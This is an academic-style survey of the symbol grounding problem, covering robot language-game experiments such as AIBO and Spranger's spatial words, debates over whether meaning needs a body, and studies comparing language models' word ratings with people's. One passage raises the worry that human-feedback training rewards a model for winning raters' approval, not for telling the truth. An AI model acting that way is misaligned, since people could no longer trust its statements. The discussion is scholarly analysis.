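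Vogt compared games in which the hearer knew the topic beforehand, games in which it found out afterwards whether it had guessed correctly, and games with neither kind of help. Without help, the hearer had to work out a word's meaning from what was present each time it heard the word. This method did not work properly on the robots, although Vogt and a colleague later got it to work in a simulation. Vogt came to regard the method as the basic way people learn words, but concluded that a learner also needs shared attention or correction to acquire a human-sized vocabulary.

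### Teaching AIBO the word "ball"

In experiments with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, a person replaced the second robot. This made it much easier to share attention, because people are good at noticing where someone is looking. But AIBO also had more than a thousand behaviours of its own and might wander off during a lesson. Steels mentions in *Social Language Learning* that a session could go badly because the robot was in a "lethargic" mood.

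In a typical lesson, the person tells AIBO to stand so that it concentrates on the game, then holds up a red ball and says "Look". AIBO follows the ball with its head, tries to touch it, and looks up at the person and back at the ball. The person says "Ball". AIBO asks "Ball?", the person answers "Yes", and AIBO stores the word with its current view. If it later calls the ball "Smiley", the name of a yellow toy, the person says "No", tells it to listen and repeats the right word.

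Asking "Ball?" guarded against speech recognition errors, because AIBO stored a new word only after the person confirmed it. The team also gave the person a separate microphone to reduce noise and gave the recogniser a long list of words that might come up. AIBO therefore had to learn what "ball" referred to, but not how to pick out a new word from speech. The object-tracking program produced AIBO's glances at the ball and the person, but they let the person see what it was attending to.

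AIBO's camera images were hard to learn from. A patch of light on the ball could look like a second object, and sometimes the ball blended into the background. In the 2001 article, Steels wrote that AIBO separated the object from its background before naming it. In the experiments reported in the later chapter, the team abandoned this step because it was too unreliable and stored whole views instead. To name an object, AIBO compared the current image with all its stored views and used the word linked to the most similar view.

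AIBO stored each view as the share of the image that each colour filled. To compare two views, it calculated (a − b)² / (a + b) for each colour, where a and b were that colour's shares in the two views, and added up the results. In an invented example, AIBO sees the ball on a grey carpet, so the image is 20% red and 80% grey. It has stored a view of the ball on a lawn (20% red, 80% green) and one of Smiley on the grey carpet (20% yellow, 80% grey). The distance to the ball on the lawn is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, while the distance to Smiley is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. AIBO says "Smiley" because the carpet matches. After a correction, it also has a view of the ball on the carpet and will probably name it correctly next time.

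The team tested AIBO with the ball, Smiley and Poo-Chi, a toy imitation of AIBO, on different days and with different lighting and backgrounds. AIBO started each of four training sessions without any words and named the object correctly 80% to 85% of the time. These averages include the early games, but guessing among three names would be right about a third of the time.

Steels and Frédéric Kaplan, who designed AIBO's language games, also tested how much the person's involvement mattered. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019), a review of the field, describes their comparison of a fully engaged partner, a partner who spoke but did not direct the robot's attention, and no partner. In the second condition, AIBO wandered around the three objects, and the person named whichever one it seemed to be looking at. Steels and Kaplan then applied the same learning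 method to the images from each condition. The table gives the percentage of correct names.

| | Engaged partner | Naming what AIBO looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Poo-Chi | 66 | 40 |
| Red ball | 92 | 84 |
| Smiley | 86 | 54 |
| All objects | 82 | 59 |

In the second condition, AIBO had often turned away by the time it processed the word, or the person had misjudged where it was looking. The robot then stored the name with a picture of something else. The ball was affected least, probably because AIBO had special hardware for following red objects and tended to keep the ball in view. Shared attention is therefore a convincing explanation for the difference, even though each column comes from only one set of images. But the comparison is weak evidence of how much correction helps, because the images themselves were worse.

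For the condition without a partner, Kaplan used a standard clustering program to sort 164 unlabelled images from the engaged lessons. It found eight groups, which seemed to reflect lighting and background more than the objects. Giving each group its best-fitting name labelled only 47% of the images correctly. Steels concluded that a learning algorithm cannot acquire the concepts it needs for communication without the influence of language. This conclusion is too broad to draw from one clustering program working with colour records that mixed each object with its background. DINOv2, the vision network in Vera's experiments, learned from unlabelled images, yet it distinguished categories well enough for agents to learn names from a few examples. The AIBO experiment is better evidence that the robot's vision was too crude for it to learn these objects without help.

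### One object, two views

Words in the Talking Heads experiment stood for categories, so the agents never had to decide whether they had seen a particular shape before. In *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, a thesis submitted in 2013, Loetzsch investigated whether robots could agree on names for individual objects, as people do when they call someone John. The robots were two Sony humanoids, and the objects included coloured boxes, buckets and foam bricks.

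The robots first looked at the empty floor to learn the background. Anything standing on the ground that later differed enough from this background counted as an object. A robot could not measure distance directly with its single camera, but it knew the camera's height and angle from the position of its joints. It could therefore calculate where the line of sight to an object's lower edge met the floor, and from this the object's position and size.

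Even so, the two robots often got different measurements for the same object. Loetzsch put all readings on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the robots across 532 recorded scenes:

| Feature | Correlation between robots | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Green to red | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Yellow to blue | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Brightness | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Height | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Width | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Distance in front | 0.45 | 0.15 |
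| Position to the side | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Hue was reliable, but position depended on where a robot stood, and width depended on which side of an object it saw. These differences in viewpoint are harder to deal with than the sensor shifts that Botoko Ekila and colleagues simulated, because they can change how objects compare. When two robots view a block from different sides, it may look wider than its neighbour to one robot and narrower to the other.

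Each agent stored typical views of objects and linked them to what Loetzsch called individuals, which had names. If two objects in the same scene matched the same stored view best, the agent created a new view and a new individual, since one object can't be in two places at once. In populations of ten agents, success rose above 95% over 25,000 games. But the agents ended up with about 17 individuals for ten objects. A red block looked tall and narrow when standing and low and wide when lying down, so an agent could easily give it two names.

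A robot cannot tell from the two views alone that they show the same block, but it can watch someone tip the block over. Loetzsch therefore let agents merge two individuals if the vision system had tracked one object from the first view to the second. This reduced the number of individuals to about 11, close to the ten real objects. Success fell to about 90%, mainly because agents that had merged two views used one name while others still used two. The count does not prove that each individual matched a single object, and Loetzsch acknowledges that agents could also merge views of different objects.

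Names that covered several views also required a different learning rule. In the guessing game, listeners lower the scores of a word's other meanings after each success. Doing the same here made the vocabulary less stable, because a name that an agent had linked to two individuals could be right for both.

The humanoids pointed with their arms only in demonstrations, because they could not recognise each other's gestures. In the experiments, a robot pointed by sending the object's coordinates to the other robot, which had to convert them to its own point of view. If two robots face each other from two metres apart, something half a metre in front of one is a metre and a half in front of the other. To convert the coordinates, each robot had to know where the other was standing. The robots worked this out from boxes with printed markers that both could see, exchanging their estimates about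 five times a second.

Loetzsch also transmitted words and feedback directly, and a person arranged the objects so that both robots could see all of them. The games took place later, with software agents using the recorded scenes. Loetzsch argues that these shortcuts do not make the study less realistic, since people also have powerful ways of sharing attention. This is reasonable for a study of naming, but it leaves open how robots would acquire those abilities. The results show that agents can cope with real differences in perception once someone has solved the problem of pointing.

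### Whose left?

Position was the least reliable feature in Loetzsch's experiments because each robot measured it from where it stood. Spranger (2016), in *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition*, made this dependence the subject of the lesson. A humanoid tutor taught another humanoid English words from three systems:

- *Near* and *far* depend on the distance from a landmark, such as a robot.
- *Front*, *back*, *left* and *right* depend on which way the robot is facing.
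- *North*, *south*, *east* and *west* depend on a fixed direction, which a marker on the wall provided.

Suppose the robots face each other and the tutor has to describe a block on its own right, which is the learner's left. The tutor calculates how the scene looks from the learner's position and says "left". If the word isn't in the learner's vocabulary, the tutor points to the block, and the learner stores the word with the direction in which it sees the block. "Front" is defined by the side of the learner's body that faces forward.

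One example gives only a rough idea of "left", since the block may be well ahead of the learner as well as to one side. The learner therefore stores a direction and a width, σ, for each word. An object whose direction differs from the stored one by an angle d has a similarity of exp(−d / 2σ). The width starts at 0.1, so if the angle is in radians, an object 0.2 away (about 11 degrees) has a similarity of 0.37. With more examples, the learner averages their directions and adjusts the width to match how much they vary. The tutor's width for "left" is 0.4, which would give the same object a similarity of 0.78.

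The learner picked up all four direction words in about 25 games and could then use them successfully as both speaker and hearer. Two tutors that already had the same categories succeeded about 98% of the time. The learner's meanings kept moving closer to the tutor's long after the 25th game, but its success depended more on how many words it knew than on how closely its meanings matched the tutor's.

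This result comes from a lesson in which the learner already knew that every word was about direction. When the tutor also used "near" and "far", the learner had to work out which system a new word belonged to. It formed one possible meaning from each system and kept the one that best separated the topic from the other objects. For example, if two blocks lie in almost the same direction but one is much closer, an unknown word for the closer one is probably about distance. The learner could still choose the wrong system, partly because the two robots measured distances and angles differently, but Spranger reports that it quickly learned words from two systems at once.

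Perspective was still easier for the robots to handle than it is for people. The tutor always took the learner's point of view, and Spranger left out descriptions in which the speaker's viewpoint gives an object a front. Steels gives an example from African languages in which a car that English speakers would place behind a tree is in front of it, because speakers treat the tree as facing the same way they do. A learner of such expressions would have to work out both whose viewpoint the speaker was using and which way the tree was supposed to face. Spranger also supplied the three systems in advance and ran the lessons on more than 800 recorded scenes, so the robots only had to learn which directions and distances the words covered.

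### Words for actions

Nevens and colleagues describe software that lets the same language-game program run on different robots. It provides common commands for the functions such games need most often, so later researchers did not have to build everything from scratch. In their colour game with Nao humanoids, the agents settled on "rilala" for reddish objects and "sobele" for bluish ones within 250 games.

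Such tools make naming experiments easier to repeat, but they give robots little to do with the words. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) criticises earlier work on how language emerges among agents for covering only object naming and largely neglecting verbs. The criticism about verbs is fair, but the earlier work was not limited to objects, since Steels's first simulated agents invented words for directions. In 1997, Steels and Vogt mentioned games in which one robot would try to get another to act. AIBO could respond to names for actions, but a person chose those names. In Loetzsch's and Spranger's experiments, the robots' bodies mainly provided viewpoints, and no robot had to move once the scenes had been recorded. Steels's original example of asking a robot for the red ball requires more, because the robot must also hand the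 ball over.

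## Does meaning require a physical body?

In most of the robot experiments, the robots' bodies contributed little more than a point of view and a good many technical problems. Steels nevertheless considered a body a clear precondition for grounding symbols. This is one step in the argument of his 2008 chapter, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A symbol is grounded if the agent has an effective method for deciding whether the symbol's concept fits an object.
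2. To solve the grounding problem, the agent has to establish that method itself, along with its concepts and words.
3. For this it needs a body with sensors and motors, and it must act without remote control.
4. It also needs a task, because a distinction only means something to an agent if it matters for what the agent is doing.
5. It needs partners whose reactions tell it whether its words worked.
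6. The language-game experiments supply all of this, and the agents end up succeeding in almost every game.

Steels concluded that the problem was solved, in the sense that researchers now understood enough to build groups of agents that develop grounded symbols.

His example of a task is picking mushrooms. Colour is meaningful to someone who needs it to avoid the poisonous ones, but if they differ from the edible ones only in shape, shape matters instead. Feedback works much as in his example of the salt. If someone asks for the wine and gets the vinegar, both people become more careful about what they count as wine.

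The second step rules out robots that learn from examples labelled by people. Steels thought the most impressive of these was a robot by Deb Roy and his collaborators, which learned words from example sentences paired with situations and then used them in new situations. The robot learned to recognise what a word applied to, but people had already decided which distinctions were worth naming. Steels believed this approach would never solve the problem.

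*The role of language in learning grounded representations* (2001) had given a more practical reason. Outside the laboratory, nobody can look inside a learner and correct its concepts. If a designer has to prepare the examples and feedback, the experiment leaves out the hard part, which is how a learner gets useful feedback from ordinary life.

### Two kinds of coupling

In the 2001 paper, Steels proposed that concepts and words should develop together, which he called *structural coupling*. He contrasted this with a divide-and-conquer approach, which he attributed to Harnad, in which an agent first learns to recognise things and then attaches names to the resulting concepts. In a language game, the agent finds out only whether the whole exchange worked. A failure may be due to the concept, the word or both, so each game influences how both develop.

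Structural coupling differs from *physical coupling*, an ongoing causal loop between an agent's words, its sensors, its actions and the objects it talks about, and an agent can have one without the other. Shakey drove up to real pyramids on command, but its programmers had fixed the meaning of "pyramid", and nothing anyone said to it could change that. The simulated agents in Steels and Belpaeme's colour study had no bodies and read their colours from a table of measurements, but their words and categories shaped each other in every game.

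This is awkward for Steels's 2008 argument. He illustrates it with humanoid robots that walk up to a table of colour samples, but refers readers to the colour study for the details. The best evidence that language aligns concepts therefore comes from agents with structural coupling but no physical coupling.

An agent might need a body to acquire meanings, to keep them, or only to check whether its words fit the things around it. Steels argues that an agent needs a body to acquire them.

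The second claim is the least plausible. Agents in the Talking Heads experiment spent much of their time as stored software, waiting for a free camera. If meaning required a running loop, their words would have lost their meaning whenever the agents were unloaded and regained it when they returned. People also still mean something by "elephant" when no elephant is in sight. Steels stresses that speakers constantly adjust their words to one another, so an agent stored for long enough might come back with an outdated vocabulary. To catch up, it would need conversation, but not necessarily a body.

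The third claim is close to a truism. To find out whether the thing on the floor is a ball, an agent needs a sensor or a helper who has one. But this doesn't show that the agent must have learned the word that way.

### Is a recognition method enough?

Searle would reject the first step of the argument, because he denied that any robot could have *intentionality*, the feature of mental states that makes them about something, merely by running a program. He thought intentionality was a biological phenomenon that probably depended on specific biochemistry, as lactation and photosynthesis do. Steels answered that what matters is often a system's organisation, not its material. His example was money, which kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the lira because it depends on agreements and trust, not on the metal in the coins. He also pointed out that even photosynthesis can use different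 materials.

This shows that some processes survive a change of material, but it does not show that intentionality does. A high success rate could not show it either, because Searle would expect a robot without intentionality to be able to play just as well. Steels's argument works only for readers who already accept that the ability to use a symbol correctly is what matters.

Even for them, the requirement of a recognition method is easy to meet. By Steels's 2001 definition, a pocket calculator has grounded representations of numbers, because pressing a key directly activates them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second step, which concerns where a method comes from, not what the agent can do with it. Suppose one robot learned to recognise balls from labelled pictures and another learned the same method in language games. By the first step, "ball" is grounded for both. Steels's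 objection to labelled examples is a good reason to think that the first robot's training cannot explain how meanings originate, but not that its words have no meaning.

The experiments do not fully satisfy the second step either. Steels writes that no human design supplied the symbols or their semantics. That is true of the words and the categories, but the designers supplied the script of the game, the sensors and the scoring rules. When Roy asked him at the workshop what he meant by innate and learned, Steels replied that the basic hardware was innate, such as a memory that links words and meanings in both directions. This is a fair answer, because children are not born as blank slates either. But the designers had already decided what would matter to the agents. An agent that gets three numbers for each colour and has to tell colour samples apart can hardly develop anything except colour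 categories.

Steels's own chapter sets a higher standard, which he illustrates with a drawing of a double-decker bus by four-year-old Monica. She put the conductor and his ticket machine in the middle and made the windows bigger towards the front, where, Steels suggests, children most like to sit. He takes this to mean that the problem is solved only once we understand, at least in principle, how individuals choose which meanings are worth expressing, take perspectives and combine meanings. The colour game covers very little of this, since its agents had no favourite colours and nothing they wanted to say about colours.

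Steels also limits his claim to symbols that can be grounded through perception. He concedes that words like "serendipity" and "holy water" never will be, since holy water looks like any other water. Even "Bordeaux" is nearly impossible to ground with a pattern recogniser, unless the agent is a connoisseur or can read the label. His solution therefore excludes much of an adult's vocabulary.

### From labels to a language

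Cangelosi (2011), in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, partly agreed with Steels's conclusion. He divided the problem into three parts: how an agent links symbols to things, how it relates symbols to one another, and how a group comes to share its symbols. He thought the Talking Heads and similar experiments had made much progress on linking and sharing, but that relating symbols to one another had "not really been solved at all".

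His reason goes back to Harnad, who held that a symbol must belong to a system with rules for combining its parts. A word that an agent merely associates with red things is what the philosopher Charles Peirce called an index, as smoke is an index of fire. Animal calls and a child's first words may work this way. In a full language, words also get part of their meaning from their relations to other words, which is how people can talk about abstract things. Cangelosi objected that robot models with grammar often gave the agents their syntactic categories in advance, when the models should have explained where those categories came from. He also asked why, if the problem was solved, nobody had built a robot that learned language as children do.

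Later experiments have narrowed this gap. Botoko Ekila and colleagues' learner formed its own word categories from concepts grounded in sensor readings, but its operations were built in and it talked only about simple solids. Cangelosi's criticism therefore still applies to most, but no longer all, of language. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still lists symbol grounding as an unsolved problem.

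### How much of a body?

The claim that an agent needs a physical body is the weakest step in Steels's argument. At the workshop, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro pointed out that people could play the colour game sitting around a table, which did not seem to require much embodiment. Steels replied that the players would still need eyes and a way to point. He added that languages have expressions such as "your left" and "my left" because speakers have bodies in different places.

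This is a good explanation of why such words exist, but it shows only that a learner needs a viewpoint, which a camera in a simulated room also has. Spranger's robots did not move while learning "left" from recorded scenes.

Other experiments lacked even that. The concept-learning method described earlier worked as well for chemical measurements of wine and credit-card records as it did for images of solids. In one of Cangelosi's own simulations, agents foraged for mushrooms in a two-dimensional world and had to avoid poisonous toadstools. They learned to tell the two apart and gradually evolved a shared vocabulary for them. This supports Steels's view that a task makes distinctions matter, but the agents had no physical bodies.

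Instruments had to measure the wine, as someone who thinks meaning requires a body could point out, and numbers unconnected to wine would not have worked. But the agents did not need to own the instruments or move them around. They needed data that varied with the things they talked about, and feedback on whether they had picked out the right one.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines embodiment as presence in physical space, and grounding as giving symbols consistent values based on things outside the symbol system. Ma and Narayanan divide intelligence into motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics alone. The other three need grounding because an agent has to know which states are better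 than others and see what its actions change. They argue that a digital environment with stable rules can provide that grounding as well as a physical one.

They imagine a language model that works on the internet, keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools and has to earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. A human helper makes transfers and gets it past bot checks, but all the ideas must come from the agent. It could sell code fixes or small programs, compare their earnings and do more of whatever pays best. The example is partly realistic. In a blog post on how the debate has changed since 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models are now more often part of systems that use tools.

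The example makes it plausible that such an agent could ground "file", "invoice" or "error message", since it deals with these things directly. It gives less reason to think the agent could ground "slippery" or "heavy". Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That may be enough for a theory of intelligence, but a theory of meaning is left with the question of how well the agent would understand many ordinary words.

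### What an octopus could learn

A text-only model has no body and no sensor readings. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that such a model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding e means recovering i. The intent concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. They argue that a model that sees only the expressions has no way to work out the intents.

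In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus may pass for B as long as A only wants to chat. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller gave a similar message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

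The octopus story contains two arguments. One is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut if it saw one. That seems right, but it concerns recognizing the thing a word refers to, and a person who knows "quinine" only from books would also fail to pick it out from a row of white powders. The other is that the octopus would eventually reveal in conversation that it does not understand. This prediction has not held up well. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, later language models often give plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller cannot attribute this to the amount of text the models were trained on, because they held that the amount makes no difference.

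In a second example, Bender and Koller imagined a model that trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then has to run one. They thought this an absurd request because the model has never seen what any program does. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes tests that list inputs and expected outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers gave it the ability to recognise and interpret them. But whether a model can learn to do this by itself is an empirical question. Ordinary text also contains questions with answers, instructions with results and people correcting each other, so the line between form and evidence about meaning is less sharp than it must be for their argument to hold.

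Bender and Koller did not insist on a body either. They thought a model might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from conversations labeled to show whether people had understood each other. Their evidence from child development mostly concerns interaction with other people. Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a live speaker but not to a recording. Toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Television offers both pictures and sound, so these findings support Steels's case for partners and shared attention much more than his case for bodies.

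### Meaning as a web of concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) accused Bender and Koller of assuming, without showing, that meaning depends on reference. Many meaningful expressions refer to nothing. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although there cannot be one, and "aphid-sized accordion" although presumably nobody has made one. Other expressions refer to things that are not physical objects, such as a treaty, which remains in force even if someone burns the paper it is written on.

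Their best example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps out of glass, issue them as radio tags inside the envelope or sell them entirely online. No one has considered all these possibilities, yet people would recognise each as a stamp because someone pays for it so that a letter gets delivered. On this view, the meaning of "stamp" is mainly its *conceptual role*, its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. If people invent a new way to pay, the concept of a stamp changes too, without anyone having to see a stamp.

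Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach a model how concepts relate to one another because people who have those concepts wrote it. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. In the same way, a model may be able to infer something about human concepts from the sentences those concepts produced. Mathematicians have shown that they can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional system from a single quantity measured over time, so even a limited record may reveal a lot about its source.

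The stamp example is a convincing objection to the idea that a word's meaning is a way of recognising the thing it names, and so to the first step of Steels's argument. It does not show that relations alone are enough for every word. Knowing that coconuts grow on palms and contain milk would help the octopus describe one, but at some point a description has to connect with something the octopus can detect. Piantadosi and Hill largely accept this. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and they grant that perception and action may be necessary for the richest, most human-like understanding. People also meant something by "water" before they knew it was H₂O, and learning this enriched that meaning.

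The two sides therefore agree on more than it seems, since both think the octopus knows something about coconuts and lacks something else. They disagree over whether what it knows counts as meaning, which depends partly on one's theory of meaning. In a survey, Millière and a co-author (2026) likewise trace many disputes over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

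### Borrowed reference and missing intentions

A model might also refer to things by borrowing reference from people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2024 argument by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without ever having perceived them, because the speakers belong to a community where these names have a history of use. Models trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way.

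Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that borrowing a word requires an intention to borrow it. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. More generally, they argue that what speakers say depends on what they intend. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is actually a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false because she intended to talk about the animal, even though her sentence is true if "bat" means the sports equipment.

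The speaker's intention can be unconscious, as long as her internal representations of bats, which correspond to the word, explain why she said it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such representations, because training only teaches them how pieces of text follow one another. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment.

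This last point holds only for the first step of processing. The model then adjusts the vector according to the surrounding words, so "bat" gets a different vector in a report on a cricket match than in an article about caves. Whether such a vector amounts to an intention is still debatable.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument against conceptual roles. The rule for "and" is that "A and B" is true only if A and B are both true. An electronic AND-gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, but no one would say it means "and". So a structure alone does not determine what it is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are more sympathetic to language models, agree that matching structure is not enough, because it is too easy to find some match between any two sets of things.

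Hattiangadi and Schoubye then imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on its texts would be identical to one trained on English, so, they argue, the meanings cannot have made any difference. This argument is less persuasive, because people write about rain, umbrellas and wet shoes together when these things occur together. For the other community to produce the same texts, its words would have to stand for things that are related in all the same ways. That would rule out most wild reinterpretations, though perhaps not all.

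Hattiangadi and Schoubye's theory may also allow that Steels's agents mean something by their words. An agent in the Talking Heads experiment said a word because an internal category matched the shape it was looking at. This seems close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an unconscious intention, although they do not discuss such agents. If it meets their requirement, a camera on a stand with a few hundred words could mean something by them, while a fluent chatbot could not. The difference would be the link between the category, the shape and the word, which a simulated agent can have too.

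### When feedback reaches the words

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend text-only models without relying on conceptual roles or intentions. They argue that for a representation to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing and must have acquired the function of doing so through learning. Having this function makes it possible for the representation to be wrong.

They think text can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their statements about it still refer to it because their knowledge goes back to people who have. A language model adds one more link to this chain. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* describes this inheritance less favorably, saying that the models add nothing to the grounding of human language and can only take away from it by making things up.

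The second condition is harder to meet, since a model trained only to predict the next word can be wrong only about the next word. But developers usually train chatbots further with human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question, partly by whether they are true. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model ranks highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the language model the function of producing true statements, so it can fail by saying something false about the world.

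One difficulty is that the people who rank the answers can only reward what they believe to be true, so the training fits the function of agreeing with them almost as well as the function of telling the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to a related worry by noting that a system can often be wrong and still represent the world, as when a nervous animal keeps detecting predators that are not there. This explains how errors are possible, but not why the model's function is to tell the truth rather than to win approval. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with them that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

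SayCan, a system from 2022, connects a language model to a robot that can carry out requests such as "bring me an apple". The model breaks the request down into steps, such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other software moves the robot. The model does not learn from what happens next, so if the robot drops the apple, nothing changes in how the model uses the word "apple". Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from their account that the robot's body does not help ground the model's words.

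They contrast this with an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a simulated three-dimensional room. It moved around, looked at unfamiliar objects and received messages such as "This is a dax". The experimenters then shuffled the objects and told it to pick up a dax, and the agent learned from whether it succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words refer to the objects in its virtual world. The agent had no physical body, but the outcome of its actions affected how it used its words. If SayCan's language model were trained on the robot's successes and failures, it could meet the same condition with real apples.

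## What text and images each teach a model about physical words

Whether a model that has only read about coconuts knows what "coconut" means depends partly on one's theory of meaning. But researchers can measure how closely a model's judgements about such words match those of people who have seen, held and tasted what the words refer to, and whether learning from pictures makes the match closer.

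### How models and people rate the same words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared ratings of 4,442 words. In two earlier surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people, the participants had scored words on 18 features:

- *Non-sensory* (seven features), such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, how large the thing is and how easy it is to picture
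- *Sensory* (six), for how strongly people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body
- *Motor* (five), for how much they experience it by using their hands and arms, legs and feet, mouth and throat, torso, or the rest of the head

Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all since replaced by newer models. They checked whether each model agreed with an individual person as closely as two people agreed with each other. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

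| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (of 7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (of 6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (of 5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Models reached human-level agreement less often for the senses than for the non-sensory features, and least often for movement. But the decline differed greatly between models, since only GPT-4 had any matches in the last two rows.

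In another analysis, Xu and colleagues combined all the ratings in a group and checked whether the same words came out as similar for models and people. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high on smell, but pasta is closer to noodles once taste and appearance count too. For the OpenAI models, the correlation with people was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was about 0.23 lower for both. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write about movements less often, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Neither suggestion explains why the Google models' correlation fell as much for the senses as for movement.

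As far as outsiders know, GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. If the images helped, GPT-4 and Gemini should improve most over the text-only models on features connected with sight. Xu and colleagues measured each feature's connection with sight by correlating people's ratings for that feature with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to picture and almost zero for taste. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the more visual features, and the connection with sight accounted for 70% of the variation in its gains. It accounted for 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

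This is weaker evidence that images help than it looks, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with a person was 2.8 standard deviations below the agreement between two people, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Pictures contain little information about taste, so something else in GPT-4's training probably helped. Gemini had also learned from images, but its agreement with a person on taste was still 5.0 standard deviations below the agreement between two people.

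### Training on human ratings

A model may also give poor ratings because it uses the scale badly, even if it knows what the ratings are about. An experiment in reply to Xu and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's sensory and motor ratings of 2,358 English words. They then tested it on 1,572 other words by comparing which words the model and people found similar. Training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.72.

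One example is "shouter", which the original model rated fairly evenly across the senses and body parts. After training, the ratings peaked at hearing and the mouth, as people's do. The training gave the model no new experience of shouting, so it must have drawn on what it had already learned about shouters.

The improvement also carried over between languages. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on the English words. Although this version was trained only on ratings of the senses, its correlation with people's ratings of movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

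However, a version trained on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved at rating words. For touch, the correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.53, while the version trained on English ratings reached 0.83. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from practice at this task. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues attribute this to people giving most words almost the same low rating for taste.

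The untrained model's results also count against the idea that images explain GPT-4's success. GPT-4o-mini can take images as input too, but its sight ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

### What comes to mind for an abstract word

A rating question specifies which feature the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, without this hint, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. These words have no look or smell of their own, but people still connect them with experience. Someone who hears "art" may think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

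Psychologists had already collected such lists from people for 293 abstract nouns and sorted the answers into things one perceives or does, feelings and other inner states, social situations, and associations with other words. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the models' answers in the same way. For each kind of answer, they tested whether its frequency in the models' lists correlated with its frequency in people's lists across the nouns. A model scores well if it mentions feelings for the same nouns as people do, even if it mentions them less often overall.

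The best model reached an average correlation of 0.38 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.30, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. In a second experiment, with 235 other abstract words and a different way of sorting the answers, the best model reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. These human figures come from averages over groups, so one person's list would match the average less well. The models also gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people, and their lists were more like one another's than like people's. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

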